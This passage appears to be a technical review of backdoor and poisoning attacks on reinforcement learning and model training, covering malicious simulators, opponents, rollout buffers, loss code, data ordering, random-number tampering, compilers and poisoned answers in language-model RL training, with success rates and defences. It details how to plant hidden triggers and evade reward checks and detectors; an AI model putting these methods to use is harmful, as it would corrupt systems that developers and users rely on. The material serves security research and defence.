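R′ = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and R′ = 0 − γV(s′) for any other,

where V(s′) is the value of the state that follows. Suppose that γ = 0.9, and that the target action leads to a state worth 10 while the agent's preferred action leads to one worth 40. The rewards are −8 and −36. Adding the discounted future returns of 9 and 36 gives totals of 1 and 0. The future cancels out, so the target action is always better by exactly 1, however bad its consequences. The attacker also corrects the reward of the step before the trigger, so that reaching a triggered state is worth the same as reaching its ordinary version. Rathbun and colleagues prove that every policy then has the same value in ordinary states as it would without the attack.

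### During the run or afterwards

The attacker needs V(s′) to compute these rewards, which determines when the attack has to happen. TrojDRL works in the inner loop, during the run, so it has to set each reward before the later ones are known. The agent also reacts to the trigger while it is acting, which affects the rest of the run.

SleeperNets works in the outer loop, on stored data. The agent first completes a run in the true environment without seeing any trigger. The attacker then picks some steps from the record and estimates V for each by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it. Next, the attacker writes the trigger into the stored states and changes the stored rewards. The agent then learns from the edited record.

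Rathbun and colleagues argued in 2024 that an attacker already inside the training machine needs no further access to do this. That is true of someone who controls the server or a compromised rollout buffer, but not of a simulator's author.

SleeperNets had a 100% success rate on all six tasks tested, which included driving, robot navigation and Bitcoin trading, and the attacked agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. The weak version of TrojDRL had a 57% success rate on a motorway-merging task. Its success rate was 73% in a racing game, but the agent's return there fell to 27% of normal, which any user would notice.

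### Rewards within the natural range

The false rewards in SleeperNets can grow without limit, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. On the merging task, an attack that altered 0.5% of the steps needed false rewards of about 20, whereas an agent collects only about 15 in a whole run. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) points out that a one-line check catches this by flagging any reward outside the range that the true reward function can produce. In the Atari game Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the earlier attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable these attacks without anyone noticing them.

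Suppose the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1. In one state, the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the other action has a discounted return of 9. The attacker can raise the target action's reward to at most 1, so the agent will not learn to take it. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as the strong TrojDRL attacker does, doesn't help, because the agent experiences the action's true, bad consequences.

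The new attack, Q-Incept, changes the recorded action instead. The attacker waits until the agent has taken the good action and collected its return of 9. It then adds the trigger to the stored state, replaces the stored action with a⁺ and raises the stored reward to 1, which keeps every reward in range. In the learner's record, taking a⁺ in the triggered state now has a return of 10, against 9 for the other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this method lets an attacker who always knows the agent's best action achieve both aims in any MDP.

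A real attacker has to estimate which actions were good. Q-Incept trains its own Q-network on the agent's ordinary experience and favours steps where the action was much better or much worse than average. It relabels the good actions as the target action. It keeps bad non-target actions but adds the trigger and the lowest possible reward, so that the learner associates ignoring the trigger with poor results.

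With every attack restricted to the range of rewards observed so far, the success rates were as follows.

| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% |
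| Highway Merge | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

Without the relabelling step, success on CAGE-2 fell below 5%, so the attack's success there depends mostly on relabelling. Features of the tasks may explain why results differed between them. In Breakout, the target action is to do nothing, and a player can often stand still for several frames without harm. In Frogger, one step down at the wrong moment can lose the game. The merging task offers only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot use penalties, and a crash ends the run at once. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might use such features to make backdoors harder to plant, although a 62% attack success rate is still too high to be safe.

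A user who checks Q-Incept's reward values would find nothing wrong. It is better to check the stored actions, because the relabelled ones were never executed and would not match a separate log of what the simulator did.

### Daze: an attack without rewards

All of these attackers read the agent's rewards, write them, or both. The author of a simulator such as MuJoCo can do neither if the user's own code computes the rewards. For this position Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze, which changes only which actions the simulator executes and how the returned states look. It works in four steps:

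1. In an ordinary state, the simulator executes the agent's action. With probability β, it returns the next state with the trigger added.
2. In a triggered state, the simulator compares the agent's action with a⁺. If the two are close enough, it executes nothing and returns the same state without the trigger. The agent then acts there as usual.
3. If the action is too far from a⁺, the simulator discards it and executes a random action. It continues with random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses, and marks the returned states, for example with noise. The agent is now "dazed". The number of random steps is k times the distance between the agent's action and a⁺, rounded up.
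4. After the last random step, the simulator returns an unmarked state and executes the agent's own actions again.

Suppose the agent's best action in the current state is worth 10 and a random action is worth 4 on average. If the agent takes a⁺, it gets the ordinary state back and can still earn 10. If it takes any other action, it earns about 4, so it loses about 6 by ignoring the trigger. In the experiments, k was 8, so a wrong move in a video game led to eight random moves in a row, which usually lose more reward than a single random move.

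The attacker never sees a reward, but the user's reward function penalizes random moves, because it scores what actually happened in the simulator and such moves score badly in nearly any task worth training for. The target action has no effect during training, so the agent would have no experience of the harm even if the action could be disastrous on a real robot. Taking it only loses one step, which at γ = 0.99 lowers a return of 10 to 9.9, plus or minus whatever reward the user's code gives for a step in which nothing moved.

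The attack depends on random behaviour being worse than the alternative. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state,

V_π(s) > the average of Q_π(s, a) over all actions a.

They assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one with a higher value in every state, so random choice is never part of an optimal policy. Under this assumption, they prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered MDP takes a⁺ in every triggered state and is optimal in the true environment in every ordinary state. The second theorem follows almost directly from the first, because an agent that always takes a⁺ when triggered is never dazed and otherwise experiences the true environment.

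Read strictly, the assumption excludes some ordinary tasks. If two paths to the goal are equally long, choosing between them at random doesn't reduce the agent's return. Rathbun and colleagues reply that a dazed agent will probably reach a later state where random moves do reduce its return, and that this is enough for the attack to work. An attacker would have more trouble in a task where the agent can make several random moves almost anywhere with little harm.

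### Results in simulation

The main experiments used PPO, a common algorithm that updates the policy with advantages. The trigger appeared on 1% of steps in the three MuJoCo tasks and 0.3% in the four Atari games. In the MuJoCo tasks, the target action sets every motor to −1, which makes the simulated robot fall over or stop.

| Task | Daze success | Return with Daze | Return without attack | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
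|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger (Atari) | 99.9% | 480 | 380 | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pac-Man (Atari) | 99.4% | 592 | 629 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 97.6% | 466 | 477 | 100% | 98.5% |

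Daze also worked against agents trained with other algorithms. Against TD3, which learns action values for continuous control, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in the MuJoCo tasks. Against Deep Q-Networks, it succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q*bert but only 74% in Breakout, where success improved when the attacker raised the trigger rate to 1%.

The length of the punishment, k, affects the attack's success more than the number of triggers does. In Hopper, the success rate stayed between 25% and 40% at every trigger rate with k = 1, but ranged from 86% to 98% with k = 16. Combining k = 16 with triggers on 2% of steps reduced the agent's ordinary return too far, to about 1,400.

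Some of the comparisons overstate Daze's advantage. The earlier attacks were built for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues wrote the continuous versions themselves, so the low scores in MuJoCo may not show what a determined attacker with access to rewards could do. They also report that Daze preserved returns in the Atari games much better than the earlier attacks did at the same trigger rate of 0.3%. But the returns they list for Q-Incept match those in the Q-Incept paper for lower rates, 0.1% in three games and 0.05% in Breakout. At 0.3%, that paper lists returns of 18,381 for Q*bert, 583 for Pac-Man and 392 for Frogger, so Daze has a clear lead only in Frogger. The main finding, that an attacker with no access to rewards can plant a backdoor that works more than nine times in ten, doesn't depend on how Daze compares with the earlier attacks.

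### From the simulator to a robot

In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra number attached to the robot's state, which no real sensor would report. To test a physical trigger, Rathbun and colleagues built two tasks in the PyBullet simulator and recreated them in a laboratory. In both tasks, the agent saw only depth-camera images, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. In the laboratory, this was a piece of foam hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied the object's position and size so that the agent would recognise it in a real room.

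In the first task, a small wheeled Turtlebot waits at an intersection until another robot has crossed. The target action is to drive forward at full speed. In the second, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the target action is to accelerate while turning left. In simulation, the attack succeeded 92% of the time in the first task and 93% in the second. SleeperNets succeeded 99.8% of the time at the intersection, but the agent's average return fell from 238 to 159.

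The agents completed both tasks on the real robots when the foam was absent. With the foam in view, the Turtlebot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe this is the first backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent to work on physical robots. The evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, with no success rate, so it shows that the transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

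### What the user of the simulator could see

The user can't detect Daze by checking rewards, because every reward is genuine, but the attack leaves signs in the robot's movement. Sometimes the agent commands an action and nothing moves, and at other times the robot moves for several steps in ways that don't match the agent's commands. The dazed steps made up 0.12% to 0.23% of training in the Atari games and up to 2.3% in the intersection task, not counting the triggered steps. They become rarer as the agent learns, so a user who inspects only later training will find fewer.

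Engineers often train robots with domain randomisation, in which the simulator deliberately adds noise to images and actions so that the agent copes with imperfect hardware. An attacker can advertise this as a feature of the malicious simulator and present the trigger, the noisy frames and the random moves as part of it. Large projects also run hundreds or thousands of simulations in parallel, far more than anyone can watch.

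Daze's random moves follow only when the agent fails to take one particular action after one particular image, whereas truly random noise is unrelated to what the agent just did. Rathbun and colleagues propose looking for this correlation but expect false alarms to be a problem, and no tool for this exists yet. Detectors that examine a finished policy often need clean data for comparison, which someone with only a malicious simulator does not have. For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose source code the user can read, but concede that a reader may miss the malicious lines.

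### An attack through another player

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* controls only a downloaded opponent that the victim trains against. The trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, such as standing still for four steps. The planted behaviour is a sequence of moves by the victim.

*Fox in the Henhouse* builds this opponent, called SCAB, from three parts that the attacker trains in advance. One policy plays to win. Another plays to lose as quickly as possible, even against a weak player. A detector infers the victim's last action from changes on the screen. The opponent normally plays to win, but with a small probability at each step it performs the trigger and watches the victim's response. If the victim makes the planted moves, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise it resumes playing to win.

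The victim thus earns points under the game's unaltered scoring for responding to the trigger. As in TrojDRL, the attack rewards the desired response, but here the reward comes from the opponent's play and arrives over many later steps. Agents with a memory are therefore easier to attack. The tests used three two-player Atari games with a 3% trigger probability. In Boxing, the trigger worked 91% of the time on PPO agents whose networks had a memory (an LSTM), and 35% of the time on those that saw only the last ten frames. In Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the opponent, the best result was 48%.

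Any later opponent that knows the trigger can exploit the backdoor. When an opponent made trigger moves on 30% of its steps, the average return of the Boxing agent with a memory fell from 82.6 to 13.1, which is the source of the headline claim that the attack can cut returns by over 80%. The memoryless agent's return in the same game fell only from 87.6 to 57.1.

A user watching this training run would see an opponent that occasionally freezes and sometimes plays badly afterwards, which is not unusual for a downloaded game-playing agent. The training curves also look plausible to a user who has nothing to compare them with. In one set of Pong runs, the average training return was 19.4 with a clean opponent, 15.8 at a trigger probability of 3% and 12.8 at 5%, so a user who also trained against a clean opponent might well become suspicious. Continued training against normal opponents is a weak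 remedy. In Surround, another of the games, 128,000 additional steps reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83% to 70%.

The attack may be easiest to notice from the files the opponent comes in. The opponent has to keep a running total of its reward and switch between policies, which an ordinary neural network file does not do, so it has to come with program code. A user who expected only a file of weights would have a reason to read the code.

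## Altering the training code itself

An attacker who can change the training code can interfere with every step of the calculation that turns experience into new weights, whereas a malicious simulator or opponent can influence a learner only through the experience it collects. When the code is altered, the environment, its rewards and the agent's actions may all be genuine, so a user who checks them finds nothing wrong.

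### The update and its inputs

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, change the policy by a policy-gradient update. The learning step takes a batch of n records from the rollout buffer and computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ Â(s, a) · log π_θ(a | s).

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, Â is an estimate of the advantage, and the sum runs over the records in the batch. The optimiser, the component that changes the weights, then replaces θ with

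θ − η · ∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimiser moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Real systems refine this basic update. For example, PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round, and many optimisers average recent gradients.

Rewards enter the update through the advantage. A simple estimate is Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is usually a second network trained on the same rewards.

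Suppose a single weight x controls the untrained robot's choice in the middle square of the corridor, and the probability of going right is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 0, both moves are equally likely. The advantages are +0.21 for right and −0.21 for left, so with η = 1 an average update raises x to 0.105 and the probability of going right to 52.6%. If an attacker has reversed the sign of the advantage, the probability falls to 47.4%, and the error repeats in every round.

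| Input to the update | What control of it gives an attacker | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored observations | adds a trigger to chosen states | reinforcement learning |
| Stored rewards | makes chosen actions look better or worse | reinforcement learning |
| Advantage | sets the direction and size of each update, whatever the rewards were | follows from the equation |
| Loss | adds a training goal of the attacker's own | image and text classifiers |
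| Optimiser | writes any weights at all | follows from the equation |
| Random numbers | choose the starting weights, the actions the agent tries and the records it learns from | classifiers; text and image generators |
| Batch order | gives some genuine records more influence than others | image and text classifiers |

### From the advantage to the weights

An attacker who controls the advantage can reproduce any reward poisoning. Suppose an attacker on the environment replaces each reward r with a false reward r̂, and the learning step computes advantages from r̂ and updates the weights. An attacker inside the training code can read the true rewards, work out what r̂ would have been, and pass the resulting advantages to the same update. The value network also learns from rewards, so this attacker must train it on r̂ too. Both attacks then produce the same weights and so the same policy,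 which generates the same rollouts if the random numbers are the same. The argument repeats for every round, so both runs end with the same policy.

In the corridor, the code attacker can match the effect of the extra 0.5 reward by setting the advantages to +0.19 for left and −0.19 for right. The recorded rewards are still 0 and 1.

Reward clipping can stop the large false rewards of SleeperNets, but it doesn't stop an attacker who alters the training code to set the advantage directly, after any clipping. The altered code can assign an advantage of +1 to the target action and −1 to every other action, whatever happens later in the run.

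The optimiser's final step stores the new weights. An attacker who controls that step can replace the calculated weights with weights θ† from another source. This attacker doesn't have to keep rewards plausible, use only possible transitions or limit how many records they alter. In the earlier example of states A and B, the stored weights can make the agent choose "go", which changing the transitions between those states could not do.

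An attacker who controls the training code also controls the data. The training program has to load every record before learning from it, so malicious code can make any edit that a data attacker could make, even after the user has checked the stored files. It can also replace the optimiser or switch off clipping, which poisoned data can't do.

The user's network must still be able to represent the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker also has to obtain θ†, either by hiding a large set of numbers in a software package or by computing it on the victim's machine. Suddenly replacing the weights might also cause a visible jump in the training curves. The published attacks on training code avoid these difficulties by making a small change and relying on ordinary training to produce the behaviour.

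### TrojanentRL: a malicious rollout buffer

Vyas and colleagues built the TrojanentRL attack into a rollout buffer. In their threat model, the attacker inserts malicious code into an open-source library but has no access to the victim's scripts, machine or network design. When a developer downloads the library and starts training, the code plants the backdoor. They consider the system compromised as soon as the developer adds the component, since training only carries out the attack.

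The attack depends on developers not changing the code they download. Vyas and colleagues argue that developers treat buffers as black boxes because even minor changes to training code can harm performance. They support this partly by citing the paper that introduced Mamba, a network architecture for modelling sequences. That paper is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning developers work.

The malicious buffer contains a small detector for a white patch in the corner of the game screen. When the detector finds the patch in an observation, the buffer alters the reward to favour the target action. It handles all other records normally, so the agent learns to play as usual when the patch is absent. The paper's main text describes the buffer as changing rewards but not actions, which conflicts with a diagram caption that describes it as changing states and actions.

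Vyas and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games for 80 million steps each. The buffer altered 0.020% of the samples in Pong (16,000) and 0.025% in each of the other games (20,000 each). The table compares the results with those of TrojDRL and BadRL, two attacks that assume access to the whole training codebase. The third column gives the fall in the agent's return when the trigger appears, and the fourth gives the return without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean agent's.

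| Game | TrojanentRL success | Fall in return with trigger | Return without trigger | TrojDRL success | BadRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pong | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 98.7% | 75.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 31.3% | 70.9% | 89.5% | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 40.8% | 97.8% | 26.9% | 89.9% |
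| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

The attack steered the agent reliably in three games and hardly at all in the other three. Breakout has four actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action 25% of the time, close to the measured 29.9%. In Space Invaders, the trigger cut the agent's return by more than three-quarters even though the agent seldom took the target action. The trigger mostly disrupted play in that game, which may be enough for sabotage but not for an attacker who wants a particular action.

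The low scores may be partly due to the experimental set-up. TrojDRL reached only 26.9% on Breakout in these tests, compared with 99% in the Q-Incept experiments. Vyas and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A malicious buffer holds completed runs, so an attack through it could probably do better by using SleeperNets or Q-Incept, both developed by Rathbun and colleagues. Vyas and colleagues did not test either method in a malicious buffer.

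Retraining is a standard remedy for a backdoor because resetting the weights erases it. It fails against TrojanentRL if the developer retrains with the same buffer, which poisons the new run too. Changing the network architecture doesn't help either. Vyas and colleagues therefore call the attack completely robust against every reinforcement learning defence that relies on retraining or fine-tuning.

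They argue this from the reuse of the code but did not measure it. They tested two published defences only against TrojDRL and InfrectroRL, their second attack, which edits the weights of a finished policy. Both defences restored TrojDRL agents to nearly normal play, with average scores of 20.9 and 20.0 out of 21 in Pong. TrojanentRL poisons the agent's experience in a similar way, so the same defences would probably remove its backdoor too if a developer applied them with a clean buffer.

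### Adding a second goal to the loss

Attacks on training code have a longer history in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model.

For each batch, the malicious code makes copies of some inputs, adds the trigger to them and gives them the attacker's labels. It then returns

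L_blind = α₀ · L_main + α₁ · L_backdoor + α₂ · L_evasion.

The first term is the user's own loss, the second measures how well the model has learned the backdoor, and the optional third trains the model to evade detectors. The original optimiser then minimises the combined loss.

The coefficients are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls. A blind attacker can't experiment to find good values, so the code calculates them during training. It picks the non-negative coefficients, adding up to 1, that minimise the length of the combined gradient. For example, if the gradients of the first two losses are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.9, and a small step lowers both losses at the same rate.

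Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked an image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet, using a nine-pixel trigger. The classifier gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy was 65.3% with or without the attack. In other tests, a single pixel was enough. They also gave a second function to a model that counted the faces in a photograph with 87% accuracy. When the trigger was present, the model instead identified four particular people, with 62% accuracy. In a third case, the attacker did not need to alter any input, because the model classified film reviews that mentioned a certain director as positive 98% of the time.

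The evasion term defeated examples of the three kinds of defence available at the time and reduced accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Ordinary software tests would not have helped much either, because the tests in the three most popular code collections for the PyTorch framework checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing the model's computational graph, the record of operations behind each loss, with a signed copy at every training step. This defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. An attacker who also controls the optimiser could change the weights without altering the graph.

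In reinforcement learning, the same attack would add a term such as −log π_θ(a⁺ | δ(s)) to the policy's loss. Minimising this term makes the target action a⁺ likely in triggered states δ(s). The term doesn't depend on rewards or advantages, and the agent never has to encounter the trigger in its environment. The attack therefore looks easy to transfer to reinforcement learning, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested it only on image and text models.

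### Changing the order of the data

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each randomly chosen batch of training examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who chooses the batches can damage a model or plant a backdoor without changing any of the examples.

The order matters because each update changes the weights at which the next batch's gradient is computed. After batch 1 and then batch 2, the weights are approximately

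θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the starting weights and H₂ describes how the second gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the batches replaces the last term with η²H₁g₂. Suppose one batch pulls a weight towards +1 with loss ½(θ − 1)², and the other pulls it towards −1 with loss ½(θ + 1)². Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the weight ends at −0.01 if the first batch comes first and at +0.01 if it comes last. The later batch has slightly more influence, and an attacker can exploit that difference thousands of times.

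In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same data and sorts the examples by how badly the substitute predicts them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, normal training reached a test accuracy of 90.5%. Reordering whole batches lowered it to about 79%. When the attacker rearranged examples between batches, the best accuracy was about 30%, which the model reached in the first epoch (one pass through the data), before the rearranging began. After that, the model did little better than guess. On a news classification task, reordering whole batches did almost no damage.

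To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for genuine examples whose combined gradient resembles the gradient of a poisoned batch:

minimise ‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(genuine batch)‖.

The model then receives nearly the same update that poisoned data would have given it. With a trigger that altered 30% of the image, this attack had an average success rate of 91% when the attacker could read the model's weights, and up to 68% when the attacker could not. Training on openly poisoned data had a success rate of over 99%. The results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger pattern of the same strength worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% with no attack.

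The attack on batch order may be weaker in reinforcement learning. When Shumailov and colleagues sampled fresh batches in each epoch, reordering them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points. A policy-gradient learner also works with fresh data, since it usually discards its rollouts after a few passes. Deep Q-Networks are a better target because they draw batches from a large store of old experience, so the attacker has many records to choose from. Both points are inferences from how the algorithms work, since Shumailov and colleagues tested only image and text classifiers in their 2021 experiments.

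### Tampering with random numbers

Training programs use random numbers to choose batches, set the initial weights and select actions. A pseudorandom number generator computes these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how an attacker could exploit this. In a simple case, every weight in a layer starts with the same value, so all of them receive the same gradients and the network can't learn distinct features.

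Prabhu and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls the seed can harm a model's performance, privacy or fairness. One who controls a supporting library or the machine learning framework can also plant backdoors or falsify measurements of robustness. Prabhu and colleagues found weak defaults in widely used software. Keras seeds its generator with a fixed piece of text, and PyTorch uses the system clock on 32-bit Windows machines. If the clock is precise to one microsecond, an attacker who knows to within ten seconds when a program read it has only ten million seeds to try. As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the frameworks they studied runs a standard set of statistical tests on its generators.

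*Dropout Attacks* (2023) targets dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The malicious version switches off the usual number of neurons but selects them deliberately, which can make the model fail on chosen classes. Its outputs have the same form as those of normal dropout, and recording which neurons it switches off each time would be impractical for most users. The attack needs only a corrupted dropout function, so it can work even if the operator of the training server isn't malicious.

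*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows theoretically that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the algorithm's randomness, even if a verifier confirms that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm. Only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that activate the backdoor. A check on the code therefore also needs to cover the source of the random numbers.

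In 2026, researchers applied the idea to generative models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a random number then selects one. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random numbers so that the program selected the attacker's token, without changing the model's probabilities. The attack succeeded in 99.6% of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and in every trial on four larger models that had undergone safety or reasoning training. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) used tampered random numbers to make image generators reproduce a chosen picture exactly. Both papers recommend hardware that draws random numbers from quantum processes. In *Seed Hijacking*, this hardware stopped the language-model attack with a median slowdown of 0.6%, although malicious code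 that replaces the sampling function could presumably bypass it.

These two attacks act on finished models. During reinforcement learning, the same kind of control would let an attacker choose which actions the agent tries. If the random numbers always selected left in the middle square of the corridor, the robot would never reach the dock and would have no reward to learn from. Comparing stored and executed actions can expose Q-Incept, but it would find no mismatch here because the agent took the stored actions. You et al. did not test an attack on training, so this remains plausible but undemonstrated in their work.

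### Backdoors in the architecture and the compiler

Some attacks place the backdoor in the structure of the network, so changing the weights does not remove it. An extra path detects the trigger and passes a signal to later layers. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared this method with two backdoors stored in the weights. All three worked more than 90% of the time on an image classifier. After the weights were reset and each network was retrained to recognise faces, the two weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance when the trigger was present, with every face labelled as the same person. The architectural backdoor also made the model somewhat less accurate without the trigger.

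*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of later work, reports the same persistence for other backdoors of this kind and notes that no mainstream benchmark includes labeled malicious structures for testing detectors. TrojanentRL's threat model comes from these attacks. Vyas and colleagues point out that redesigning the network removes an architectural backdoor but not a malicious buffer. An extra path should work much the same way in a policy network that takes camera images as input as it does in a classifier, though the 2022 experiment used only classifiers.

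A compiler can add a backdoor even later. It translates a trained network into instructions for a particular processor, so a user can inspect the data, training code and weights and still run a different model. Ken Thompson demonstrated the equivalent problem for ordinary software in 1984. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, to insert a trigger detector into the models it compiled. The attack succeeded every time and did not change outputs for ordinary inputs. Finding the image trigger by search would take about 300 correct yes-or-no guesses in a row, which is infeasible. The text trigger would take only 22, but it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

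Clifford and colleagues suggest that such a compiler could reach users in three ways: as a program they install without checking, as a malicious contribution to an honest compiler project, or indirectly, through a model that someone else has already compiled. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a malicious compiler. The attacker designs a model that behaves normally before compilation, but the tiny numerical differences that compilers introduce give it a working backdoor. The attack succeeded in all triggered cases across six models and three compilers. In a further test, 31 of 100 publicly available models had such triggers, though nobody had planted them deliberately.

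A compiler handles a robot's policy like any other neural network, so both compiler attacks should also work in reinforcement learning. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated their attack on image and text models. They note that their map of attack points omits compilation during training. A malicious compiler at that stage could change the training update, which would affect every new model trained with it, as with TrojanentRL.

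## Corrupted environments and graders in language model training

Developers train large language models on thousands of separate tasks, which often include web pages and software tools. The tasks come from the developers' staff, public collections, outside vendors and customers. An attacker who controls one of these sources can corrupt the training without changing any training code.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

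In 2026, a typical language model goes through three kinds of training. It first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model does when it succeeds at a task.

A task begins with a prompt, such as a maths problem, a programming exercise or a request to change an order in an online shop. The model writes its answer one token at a time. In MDP terms, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In agentic tasks, the model can also call tools that run code, open web pages or query a database, and it reads the results before continuing.

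A grader, either a program or another model, then scores the answer. For maths, it usually compares the final result with a known one, and for code it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

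Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO published in 2024. PPO needs a second network to estimate the value V of each state. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt G times and uses the group's average reward instead. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two answers were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

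In its basic form, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/G) · Σᵢ Âᵢ · (1/|aᵢ|) · Σₜ log π_θ(token t of answer i | prompt and earlier tokens),

where |aᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The advantage has no index t, so it multiplies every token in the answer equally. If the correct answer in the example opens with an irrelevant slogan, the update makes the slogan more likely along with the arithmetic.

Unwanted text does little harm if it appears equally often in good and bad answers, because training then raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts. An attacker therefore has to make it appear mainly in answers that score well. Some graders score each step of a solution, but even these look for particular features rather than judging every word.

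### Answers from untrusted machines

Machines can generate answers independently and exchange them as plain text, so some projects divide the work among machines with different owners. Each machine shares its answers with the others, scores all the answers with its own copy of the grader, and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied what happens when one participant sends poisoned answers.

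The attacker sends correct answers that contain something extra, and the honest machines reward them even though the attacker cannot alter their graders or code. If a fraction f of the answers in a group are poisoned and correct and the rest are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). Their combined weight in the update is f times this, or √(f(1 − f)). This weight is greatest when half the answers are poisoned, but it is still 80% of the maximum when one fifth are.

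In the main experiments, four machines, one of them malicious, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights. Each of the 100 training rounds used 32 prompts, with 12 answers per prompt. The attacks had no trigger, so the planted behaviour could appear in any suitable answer. The table gives the result on the honest machines, with and without two defences that Blagoev and colleagues proposed.

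| Planted behaviour | Without defence | With token check | With judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | in nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | prevented | prevented |
| A wrong sum, "2 and 2 make 5" | about 90% | not prevented | succeeded until about round 50, then faded |
| Use of a code library that the attacker might own | over 50% | prevented | prevented |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | not prevented | not prevented |

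The attacker planted the wrong sum by writing solutions with the error in the middle and the correct result at the end. The honest models learned the error and sometimes carried it through to the final answer, so their accuracy fell on questions that needed that sum. Blagoev and colleagues also tested the fixed-phrase and long-answer attacks with an attacker who did not know the correct results. This attacker generated several solutions to each problem and took the most common result as correct. Both attacks worked about as well as they had when the attacker knew the correct results.

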